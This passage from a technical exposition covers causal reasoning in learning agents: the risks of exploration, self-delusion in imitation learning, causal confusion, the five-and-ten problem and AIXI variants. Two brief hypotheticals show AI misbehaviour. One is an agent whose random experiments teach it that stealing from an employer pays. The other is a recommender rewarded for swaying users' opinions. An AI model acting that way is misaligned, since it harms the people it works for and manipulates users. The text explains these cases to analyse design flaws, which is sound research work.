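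The measure can also guide learning. An arm rewarded only for its influence over the object learned to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 attempts. Adding a bonus for influence to the normal task reward helped the arm reach a 60 percent success rate four times faster. Choosing exploratory actions for their predicted influence, instead of at random, roughly doubled the speed of learning. With all the improvements combined, the arm succeeded 95 percent of the time after 3,000 attempts.

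The designers supplied much of the causal structure. They told the agent which numbers described the object, and they assumed that it could observe the full state, which rules out hidden confounders. The measure of the agent's influence covers only one step, so it misses influence that passes through a second object. It also depends on predictions from learned networks, which sometimes failed to learn the relationship between actions and objects. A bonus based on these predictions can send the agent back to places where it already expects to have influence, leaving other influences undiscovered.

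A bonus for influence may also be undesirable if the agent is influencing a person. Rewarding a recommender system for affecting its users' opinions would give it the incentive that path-specific objectives are meant to remove.

### What trials cost

An agent that never tries an action may never correct a mistaken belief about it. Suppose the lawn agent starts out believing that the grass gets wet half the time with the sprinkler off and 40 percent of the time with it on. It leaves the sprinkler off and the grass gets wet half the time, as the agent expected, so it never learns that the true figure with the sprinkler on is 85 percent. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because the agent tries the action and gets worse results than it expected, so the errors that persist are mostly underestimates.

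Occasional random actions prevent this, and they also give an agent that can predict its own choices some evidence about options it would otherwise never take. When a trial does no lasting harm, the loss from running it is limited. If the sprinkler lowered the chance of wet grass by 0.35, an agent that tossed a coin for 25 months would lose about four months of wet grass in total. If the sprinkler raises the chance by 0.35, an agent that refuses to experiment loses more than that within 13 months, and its losses continue to grow.

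This reasoning fails when a trial can do permanent damage. Suppose the untried action is watering from a new well, which would keep the grass wet 85 percent of the time unless the water is salty and kills the lawn. If the agent's only alternative gives wet grass half the time, the well does better on average as long as the chance of salt is below about 41 percent, since 0.85 × 0.59 is roughly 0.5. But the agent has no data on that chance and can't estimate it by repeated trials, because the first salty watering kills the lawn. It has to get the number from its designer, from other lawns, or from a safer test such as watering a single pot.

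A long safe record is only limited evidence that an action is safe. If an action has caused no disaster in 100 independent trials, the risk per trial could still be nearly 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that risk, an agent that repeated the action thousands of times would almost certainly cause a disaster.

Ghosh and colleagues advise against adding uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, because the noise would disturb a robot's operation and its failures have serious consequences. They regard fewer interventions as safer as well as more efficient. Even confounded records can help reduce the number of interventions, because they sometimes narrow an action's possible effects enough for the agent to reject it without a trial. A simulator can replace some of the remaining trials, but what the agent learns there about its actions depends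 on the causal model that programmers built into the simulator.

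## Learning from demonstrations without mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent can avoid many trials by copying an expert. In the usual method, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's next action from what came before, and the agent takes the predicted action. Copying can fail even when these predictions are perfect, because the expert's actions often carry information about things the agent cannot see, while the agent's copies of those actions do not.

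### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues illustrate self-delusion with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box someone opens. The model's prediction for the expert's choice is

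P(a = 1) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

so an agent that follows the model picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If the model now conditions on that choice, it reasons as though the expert had made it. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 · P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 · P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1

The same holds for box 2. The agent had no idea where the prize was, chose at random, and is now certain of success. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the belief about θ where it was:

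P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

The model describes its data correctly, since every box the expert opened contained the prize. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would not include a frog either.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the figure of ½ also depends on the causal graph. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would be identical, but the arrow would run from the action to θ, and the player would be justified in being certain that the chosen box holds the prize.

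### The five-armed bandit

Self-delusion can also persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a bandit problem with five arms, in which the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each other arm with probability 0.1.

Suppose the imitator starts by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. It began with a belief of 0.20 in each arm. Conditioning multiplies this by the chance that the expert would have pulled arm 3 and by the chance of no reward:

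Arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03

Any other given arm is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The new belief in arm 3 is 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33, so a failed attempt has made the arm look better. Intervention leaves out the middle factor:

Arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Any other given arm is best: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

This gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08. If the agent also conditioned on its own pulls as evidence, each pull of arm 3 would multiply the odds that arm 3, rather than any other given arm, was the best by six, and each failure would divide them by three. After five failures in a row, the agent would be 89 percent sure that arm 3 was the best.

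Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. The best arm was pulled this often:

| Past actions treated as | Run | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Evidence | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Interventions | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Interventions | 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the first run, the agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. Across the printed runs, the agent sticks to one arm more than expected. The first run ends with 18 pulls of the same arm, which would happen in about 1 in 10,000 runs if the agent were copying an expert who repeats the favoured arm 60 percent of the time. The simulation may have used an expert who repeats it more often than that.

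Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) reproduced the pattern in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. They trained neural networks with memory on the same bandit and generated fresh expert data for every update to rule out overfitting. The network trained by ordinary behavioural cloning closely matched the deluded policy. It predicted the expert's actions well on the expert's own runs but did much worse than the expert when it acted for itself.

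### When the problem vanishes

Self-delusion does not arise if the agent sees everything that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, because conditioning and intervening then give the same result, as they did for the fully informed hockey player. For example, an imitator that can see the prize through the side of the box avoids self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues add that many real observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts, which makes the error negligible.

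Between these cases, the result depends on whether the outcomes are more informative than the actions. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in the five-armed bandit and checked the agent after 2,000 steps. An agent that treated its past actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. When the agent treated them as the expert's actions, a small change in the error rate or the reliability could determine whether it succeeded fully or repeated its first random choice forever, which was right one time in five.

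A short calculation for the original payoffs shows why the change is so sharp. Once the agent is nearly certain of a wrong arm, its own choices add an average of 0.90 per round to the log odds favoring that arm over the best one. The rewards subtract only 0.38, so the agent stays wrong. If the best arm paid 95 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, the rewards would subtract 1.86 and the agent would recover. An erratic expert also helps, because erratic choices are weaker evidence and the agent's own choices then add less to the log odds. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the problem is worst when the expert's choices never vary and the environment is highly random.

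### The Bayesian control rule

The idea of treating an agent's own outputs as interventions predates the sequence models to which Ortega and colleagues applied it. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at Cambridge, set it out in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) and *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009).

They explain it with a statistician who has fitted a model to some data and uses it to simulate more. She would never count the simulated data as fresh evidence, since it only reflects what she already believes. But suppose the source of the data waits for her simulated value and responds to it. She now needs that value to interpret the response, but she still shouldn't learn anything from the fact that it occurred. The do-operator expresses this use of a value as an input but not as evidence.

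Their Bayesian control rule builds an agent on this principle. The designer lists the possible environments m, gives each a prior probability P(m), and supplies a policy that works well in each. After some rounds of actions a₁, a₂, … and observations o₁, o₂, …, the weight of environment m is

w(m) ∝ P(m) · Π_k P(o_k | m, earlier history, a_k)

The product contains a factor for each observation and none for the actions. To act, the agent samples an environment according to the weights and takes the action that environment's policy would take. If each policy is the best one for its environment, this is Thompson sampling, the method the simulated gamblers used in the greedy casino.

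Thompson sampling began as a heuristic, but Ortega and Braun derive it from an explicit goal. They look for the agent whose behaviour is closest on average to that of an agent tailored to the true environment, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is ordinary Bayesian prediction for a passive observer and the control rule for an agent whose actions count as interventions. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right tailored policy. Convergence may take longer than necessary because an agent following the rule never plans actions to gain information.

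Here the agent learns only the weights from experience. The designer supplies the list of environments, the policies and the assumption that the environment was fixed before the agent acted. The agent must also keep track of which symbols in its history it produced itself, which increases the number of possible histories. Ortega and colleagues give the example of three past symbols with two possible values each, which allow 8 histories if the origin of a symbol doesn't matter and 64 if each symbol may be either observed or self-made. They compare this record-keeping to the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

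### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A designer seldom has a list of all possible environments. Ortega and colleagues therefore describe a way to train a network so that it treats its own actions as interventions without ever representing the hidden facts. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. Draw the hidden fact θ at random and show it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. Have the agent state a probability for each action the expert might take next.
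3. Ask the expert what they would do at this point, and penalise the agent by −log of the probability it gave that action. This is counterfactual teaching, because nobody carries out the expert's action.
4. Draw an action from the agent's own probabilities, carry it out, and enter it in the agent's history. Discard the expert's answer.
5. Have the agent predict the observation that follows, and penalise it by −log of the probability it gave what actually happened. This is factual teaching.
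6. Return to step 2 with the same θ and the longer history.

The method works because the agent chooses without seeing θ. In the bandit training episodes where the agent's first pull is arm 3 and it fails, arm 3 is the best arm 8 percent of the time. The expert therefore names it next in 14 percent of these episodes, and the agent learns to give it that probability. Recorded demonstrations that begin with the same failed pull look the same to the agent, but in those the expert made the first choice. Arm 3 is the best arm in a third of them, and the expert pulls it again in 27 percent.

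The procedure resembles DAgger, an older algorithm that asks an expert what to do in the situations a learner gets itself into. Swamy and colleagues identify the procedure with FORWARD, a method from the same family. Such methods are usually used because small mistakes lead a learner into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem disappears as the learner's predictions become exact, whereas self-delusion remains however good the predictions are.

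### Why a fixed set of demonstrations is not enough

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who answers questions during training, so it can't be used when the designer has only recordings. Suppose the agent predicts the first action in a recording, draws its own action, and picks a different arm from the expert's. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. Switching to another recording that starts with the agent's choice doesn't help, because it may come from an episode with a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues point out that the difficulty remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence. This is an example of the general limit on what observational data can establish without causal assumptions.

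Bareinboim and colleagues write that imitation methods commonly add the assumption that the expert performs at least satisfactorily. This assumption gives the agent a standard to aim for when it doesn't know the reward, but no information about what the expert saw.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings are enough under much stronger assumptions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each recording, and each recording must include every action in every situation infinitely often. A single recording then shows how its environment responds to every action. The agent treats each recording as a hypothesis, weights it by how well the environment's responses fit what the agent has seen, and copies the expert in the recordings that fit. The five-armed bandit meets these assumptions, because an expert who tries each of the other arms 10 percent of the time eventually reveals the rewards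 of all five. The prize-or-frog problem violates the second assumption, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Other work assumes different conditions. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) uses instruments, variables that affect the expert's action only through what the imitator can observe and share no hidden cause with that action. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) uses delayed or noisy measurements of the hidden state. In each case, someone has to know that the variables have the required properties.

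### Letting the agent see its own results

An agent that is allowed to act in the environment needs neither the expert's answers nor most of these assumptions. In Vuorio and colleagues' practical method, the agent first explores. Because it doesn't know the hidden fact, its exploratory actions carry no information about that fact, so a network trained on them learns to infer the fact from the environment's responses alone. The network then labels the expert's recordings with the fact it infers, and the agent learns to imitate the expert given that label.

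They tested it on three simulated control tasks as well as the bandit. In one, a lunar lander, the controls for the left and right engines were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. The method clearly outperformed behavioural cloning in all three tasks, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. It needed no rewards, but it needed many practice runs, and the hidden fact had to stay constant during each run.

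In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use a simpler remedy. They train the model further on the results of its own actions. They imagine a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. Every recorded trade makes a profit, so a model trained on these records predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. Training it on a few of its own losing trades would correct this.

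Their experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for the first ten were always the same, but those for the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A transformer trained on their games could learn the first ten settings, but it also learned to expect the lock to open once anyone had set the last five. After further training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the gap between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a scale where zero is perfect.

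The agent's rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A model trained without expert games reached 0.05 percent. So the agent had learned most of what to do from the demonstrations, and used its own games to learn how far to trust the result.

The same remedy corrects a related mistake, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model is trained on players who choose at random, and the agent samples each move from the model's predictions of what winners do. Two thirds of winners started with a heart, so the agent usually does too. Yet it would win every time if it started with a diamond, because it would then copy winners who chose diamonds all three times. The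 model is wrong about the player's later moves, rather than about a hidden fact about the world. Repeatedly retraining it on the agent's own wins raises the agent's chance of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

Researchers disagree somewhat over whether practice of this kind is essential. Swamy and colleagues argue that interaction with the environment is both necessary and sufficient to keep an imitator from getting stuck repeating its past actions, and they doubt the guarantees behind purely offline remedies. But their lower bound shows only that in some problems an offline learner never makes up for early mistakes, so it doesn't conflict with Vuorio and colleagues' theorem, which covers problems where the recordings contain enough variety.

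### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact, but an imitator can also fail when it sees everything the expert used, if it sees other things as well and mistakes one of them for the cause of the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images showing a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. With the dashboard masked, the same network drives well.

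Both errors can make an agent repeat its last action, so they are easy to confuse. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats them as one problem, with the hazard on the road as a common cause of the braking and the light. But the remedies differ. Covering the dashboard fixes the driving network because it never needed the light. The bandit player does need its past actions to interpret its rewards, as the statistician needs her simulated value. If those actions were deleted from its history, it would have a list of wins and losses but couldn't tell which arms they came from.

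De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem in five standard tasks, two simple control problems and three Atari games. They compared an imitator that was given the expert's previous action with one that was not. In Pong, the extra information improved predictions on unseen demonstrations but lowered the score in actual play. Across the tasks, imitators that had it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did.

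They also reproduce figures from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which one network could see the car's recent path and the other could not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrated driving better but had almost twice as many collisions, so a designer who chose between the two by testing them on recorded data would pick the one that collides more.

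### Finding the expert's real reasons

De Haan and colleagues address this by searching for the variables the expert actually responded to. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network on all of them by hiding a random selection of variables at each step and giving the network a list of the hidden ones as input. The trained network can then imitate the expert using any of the sets.

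They can then choose among the sets by running the imitators and asking the expert what to do in the situations where the imitators disagree most. Alternatively, they can let different imitators perform the task and favour the variables used by those that earn the most reward. Since 30 variables allow over a billion sets, they score each variable separately and assume that a set's score is the sum of its variables' scores.

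In the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs brought the imitator close to the performance it would have had without the misleading variable, and the search picked out the right causes. Trial runs also removed the harm in two of the three Atari games and reduced it in the third. Questioning the expert worked in the control tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it was ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues could not use the PC algorithm on the recordings instead, because the faithfulness assumption fails in this setting.

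The search only works if some variable represents the brake light and nothing else. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three variables of one control task into mixtures, the result after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first needed a separate network to split the image into suitable variables. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need no rewards or questions because they vary the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that the expert used. They also assume that the variables are already separated.

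### Causal confusion since 2019

The most common form of causal confusion is the copycat problem, in which an imitator that sees the recent past repeats the expert's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trains a second network to detect traces of the previous action in the imitator's internal representation, and trains the imitator to remove them. Causal confusion also affects systems that learn what people want. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers found it in three robot tasks where a reward model learned from pairwise human preferences, even with many comparisons.

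In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to enter a seven-digit password, which requires remembering how many buttons it has pressed. To help, they also trained the network to report that number. Its reports became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. The network had presumably learned to count using cues that are reliable only when an expert controls the arm.

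Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage: the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert demonstrations include very few of the histories that a clumsy robot produces. Predicting longer sequences of actions at once reduced the problem. Their main remedy is to have a vision-language model pick out a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, and show the robot only those, so that clumsy and smooth attempts look much the same. On real robots, this method had success rates 70 percent higher than the best alternative, but a person has to specify what counts as a key moment for each task.

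Some researchers attribute the failure to the change in situations between training and use, rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations overlap. The brake light misleads the network only because the car's own driving changes when the light comes on, and if an expert labelled enough of those new situations, the false pattern would disappear from the data. The causal explanation also suggests a fix that takes less work, which is to hide the light from the network, provided that someone can tell it is not a cause.

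Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, regard this whole family of problems as a continuing hazard, because each case has needed its own fix and no fix has been shown to work for other cases. They add a new case, in which a large robot model proposes an action, a human operator sometimes overrides it, and a small network learns the difference so that it can correct later proposals. If the model wants to move the arm 10 millimetres and the operator moves it 12, the correction is 2. The network's target is the operator's action minus the proposal, so if the network is shown the proposal, it can copy that part from its input and must still predict the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch.

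The equivalence would be harmless for a network with unlimited capacity and data, but a small network trained on a few corrections cannot learn the whole task, and it discards what the large model already knew. Guo and colleagues withhold the proposal. Two hours of human data then raised the success rate on a real socket-insertion task from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

A misleading input and a hidden cause can also occur together. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) includes a maze task in which a simulated four-legged robot copies an expert that knows which way it is facing. The robot has only a compass, and a hidden wind both disturbs the compass and affects how hard the goal is to reach. If the robot uses the compass, it learns turns that suited the wind in the demonstrations, and it walks into walls when the wind changes.

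Tagor and colleagues give the imitator a causal graph of the task. They use a graphical test, the sequential π-backdoor criterion, to select the observations that are safe to use at each step, and the test excludes the compass. Their two new algorithms, trained on these observations, averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate across their tasks, while methods that ignored causes almost always failed. Earlier causal methods had worked in short mazes but not long ones. Behavioural cloning on the right variables fell from 89 percent of the expert's performance in a medium maze to 71 percent in a large one, because small errors still built up. The new methods also let the agent practise in the maze, so it learns to recover from its errors. However, the designer supplies the graph that rules out the compass.

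## Agents that predict their own actions

A model trained on demonstrations predicts actions as well as observations, which is what makes self-delusion possible. An agent that predicts its own actions has a second problem, even if it never copied anyone. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Obviously it should take the ten. But suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five. Then

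P(gets $10 | takes ten) = P(gets $10 and takes ten) / P(takes ten) = 0/0

which has no value. The agent can't compare the two bills because it has no prediction for one of them.

This certainty is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a program does with a given input is a logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own program and its input is certain of its action. The problem doesn't arise when the action is only an index that selects a distribution, because the agent never assigns its action a probability.

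### A wrong belief that keeps itself true

Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that reasons by proof instead of probability. It can read its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x, and if it takes the ten it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches for long enough it takes the five:

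1. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".
2. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.
3. S is then true. Its first half holds because the five pays 5. Its second half holds because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the ten.
4. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this.
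5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. The agent therefore proves S and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not help, since every step is valid and the agent's choice makes the conclusion true. They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, and the ten by default. An agent that searched shorter proofs first and took whichever bill the first proof showed to be better would take the ten here. But if the world's program were harder to analyse, the genuine proof would get longer while the spurious one would hardly change, so the agent might find the spurious one first.

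If an agent is slightly uncertain about its own action, the ratio that defines the conditional probability has a value, but that value can still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill takes the ten only when a hardware fault makes it do so, which happens once in 1,000 choices, and that a faulty agent drops the bill nine times out of ten. By conditioning, the agent expects 0.1 × $10 = $1 from the ten, so it takes the five. An agent that merely underrates an untried action may correct its estimate after trying the action by accident, but this agent takes the ten only during faults, so its experience supports the mistaken estimate.

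Intervening on the action would cut the arrow from the fault to the choice. The agent would then need to know what it gets for taking the ten when its circuits are working. It never experiences that combination, just as the caretaker's log has no rainy month with the sprinkler on.

Wrong beliefs about untaken actions can also survive in agents that never predict themselves, like the lawn agent that underestimated its sprinkler and never turned it on. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) contrast such cases with an older result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see every move, these errors do little harm, because any stable pattern of play they support could also be supported by correct beliefs. This is no longer true when the agent also has to learn what its rewards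 are.

### Exploration as a source of counterfactuals

The usual fix is to make the agent occasionally take every action, regardless of what it expects. If the agent with the occasional fault also takes the ten at random in 1 percent of its choices, its circuits are working most of the times it takes the ten, and the average payoff from taking it rises from $1 to about $9.18. Taking the ten at random in more than about 0.08 percent of choices would raise that average above $5.

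Exploration works only if the agent can't tell whether it is about to explore. If it can, it will condition on that too. Given that it is not exploring, it still takes the ten only because of a fault, and the ten is still worth $1, so the agent goes back to the five. Its good data about the ten apply only to cases where it explores. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent's actions harder for it to predict by having it take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

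Hiding the signal that reveals exploration can also hide information about the world, because one observation may carry both. Ideally, the agent would discard only what the observation reveals about exploration, but that requires knowing how to separate the two.

A gambler facing an unfamiliar slot machine explores to improve later plays. When an agent makes a choice only once, exploration has no later choices to improve, so the small chance of a random action serves only to keep the denominator above zero.

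Another objection is that a random trial may not show what the same action would do as a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its program. If the agent steals only in rare random experiments, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may forgive it as an anomaly, and the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If the agent stole as a policy, the interviewer would not hire it. Exploration measures the effect of acting unpredictably, which is the wrong thing to measure whenever someone responds to a prediction of the agent's behaviour, as in Newcomb's problem.

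### AIXI, a learner outside its world

The best-known theory of an ideal learning agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, avoids the five-and-ten problem by leaving the agent out of its own model. Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into percepts. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI drops programs that mispredict and plans to maximize expected total reward under the rest.

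No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

Like the Bayesian control rule, AIXI updates the weight of each hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability the hypothesis gave to each new percept. It does not count its own actions as evidence. AIXI treats all its actions as interventions because Hutter defined its hypotheses as functions that take those actions as inputs.

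*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe they are simulated by the game. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. But a real machine is part of the world it acts on, and the laws of physics govern its computations too. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are easier to compute than AIXI is.

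### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter remove this boundary in the most direct way. Their joint AIXI uses a single universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, although it still chooses its actions by planning. If it is considering action a_t, its prediction for the next percept is

P(e_t | history, a_t) = Σ_i w_i(history, a_t) · ν_i(e_t | history, a_t)

w_i(history, a_t) ∝ w_i · ν_i(history, a_t)

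Here ν_i stands for the probabilities that hypothesis i assigns. The last factor is the probability that hypothesis i assigns to everything so far, including the agent's past actions and the one the agent is considering. Weight shifts toward hypotheses that assigned the considered action a higher probability, so the agent evaluates each action under different beliefs about the world.

The lawn shows what this does to a choice. Suppose an agent knows the chance of wet grass in every case, and has two equally weighted hypotheses about the present month. Either it is dry and the sprinkler goes on with probability 0.9, or it is rainy and the sprinkler goes on with probability 0.1. Considering "on" raises the weight of the dry month to 0.9, and considering "off" lowers it to 0.1:

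P(wet | on) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73

P(wet | off) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

An agent that reasons like joint AIXI leaves the sprinkler off. One that reasons like AIXI keeps the probability of each month at one half whichever action it considers, gets 0.85 for on and 0.5 for off, and turns the sprinkler on. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe the joint model as encoding a kind of evidential decision theory. The joint agent's error need not last in this case. If it always left the sprinkler off, the grass would be wet only half the time instead of the expected 82 percent, and any hypotheses in which the agent's choice is unrelated to the month would gain weight.

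They also mention a variant that starts from the same joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. For any sequence of actions, the variant gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's model gives them, a guarantee that joint AIXI lacks.

Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result uses a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of that output. AIXI's mixture contains the copying program, which is always right, so the probability the mixture assigns to the whole run of percepts never falls below some positive number. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint model's probability for the same run goes to zero. No program can generate such a sequence, but the failure is still surprising because a person would spot the rule at once.

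The problem arises partly because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The normalised version of the joint model divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this version learns every deterministic environment, meaning that the probability it gives to the actual next percept approaches 1 whatever the sequence of actions. Together, the two results imply that in the copying environment the original model keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending, rather than continuing to predict the wrong percept.

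The positive result probably does not extend to environments with randomness, though that question remains open. It also covers only predictions of the percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always takes the five dollars could learn to predict that outcome perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the ten.

Both results allow for the worst possible sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter take this approach because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes those choices exactly. The agent's policy may never produce such a sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

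### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI assigns zero weight to the process that actually generates its data, so it lacks what game theorists call a grain of truth. Adding the agent's policy to its hypotheses does not fix this, because the addition changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its policy, and the new policy may again be missing.

Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. If a program queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle can answer at random. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

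*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over that same class. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its main limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

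### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different design in 2023. Their Self-AIXI keeps one mixture over environments and another, ζ, over the policies it might be running. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as predicting its own future behaviour instead of planning over all future sequences of actions. It takes the action with the highest value of

Q(history, a) = expected total reward if the agent does a now and then acts as ζ predicts

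The agent improves on its predicted behaviour at every step, so ζ can learn to predict further improvements. The agent uses its own actions to update its beliefs about its policy, and percepts to update its beliefs about the environment. It can therefore predict its own behaviour without treating its choice as evidence about the environment.

A wrong self-prediction can still sustain itself. Suppose that going left pays $5, while going right leads to a second choice between $10 and nothing. If ζ predicts only a 30 percent chance that the agent would take the $10, going right looks worth $3. The agent goes left and never reaches the second choice, where it would have taken the $10 every time. A few random trips to the right would raise ζ's estimate, and once it passed 50 percent, the agent would go right by choice.

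Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but they assumed that its hypotheses included its own policy. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues have since shown how to satisfy that assumption with reflective oracles. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, object that the proof also needed other strong assumptions, and show that Self-AIXI gets arbitrarily close to optimal without those if it explores at random.

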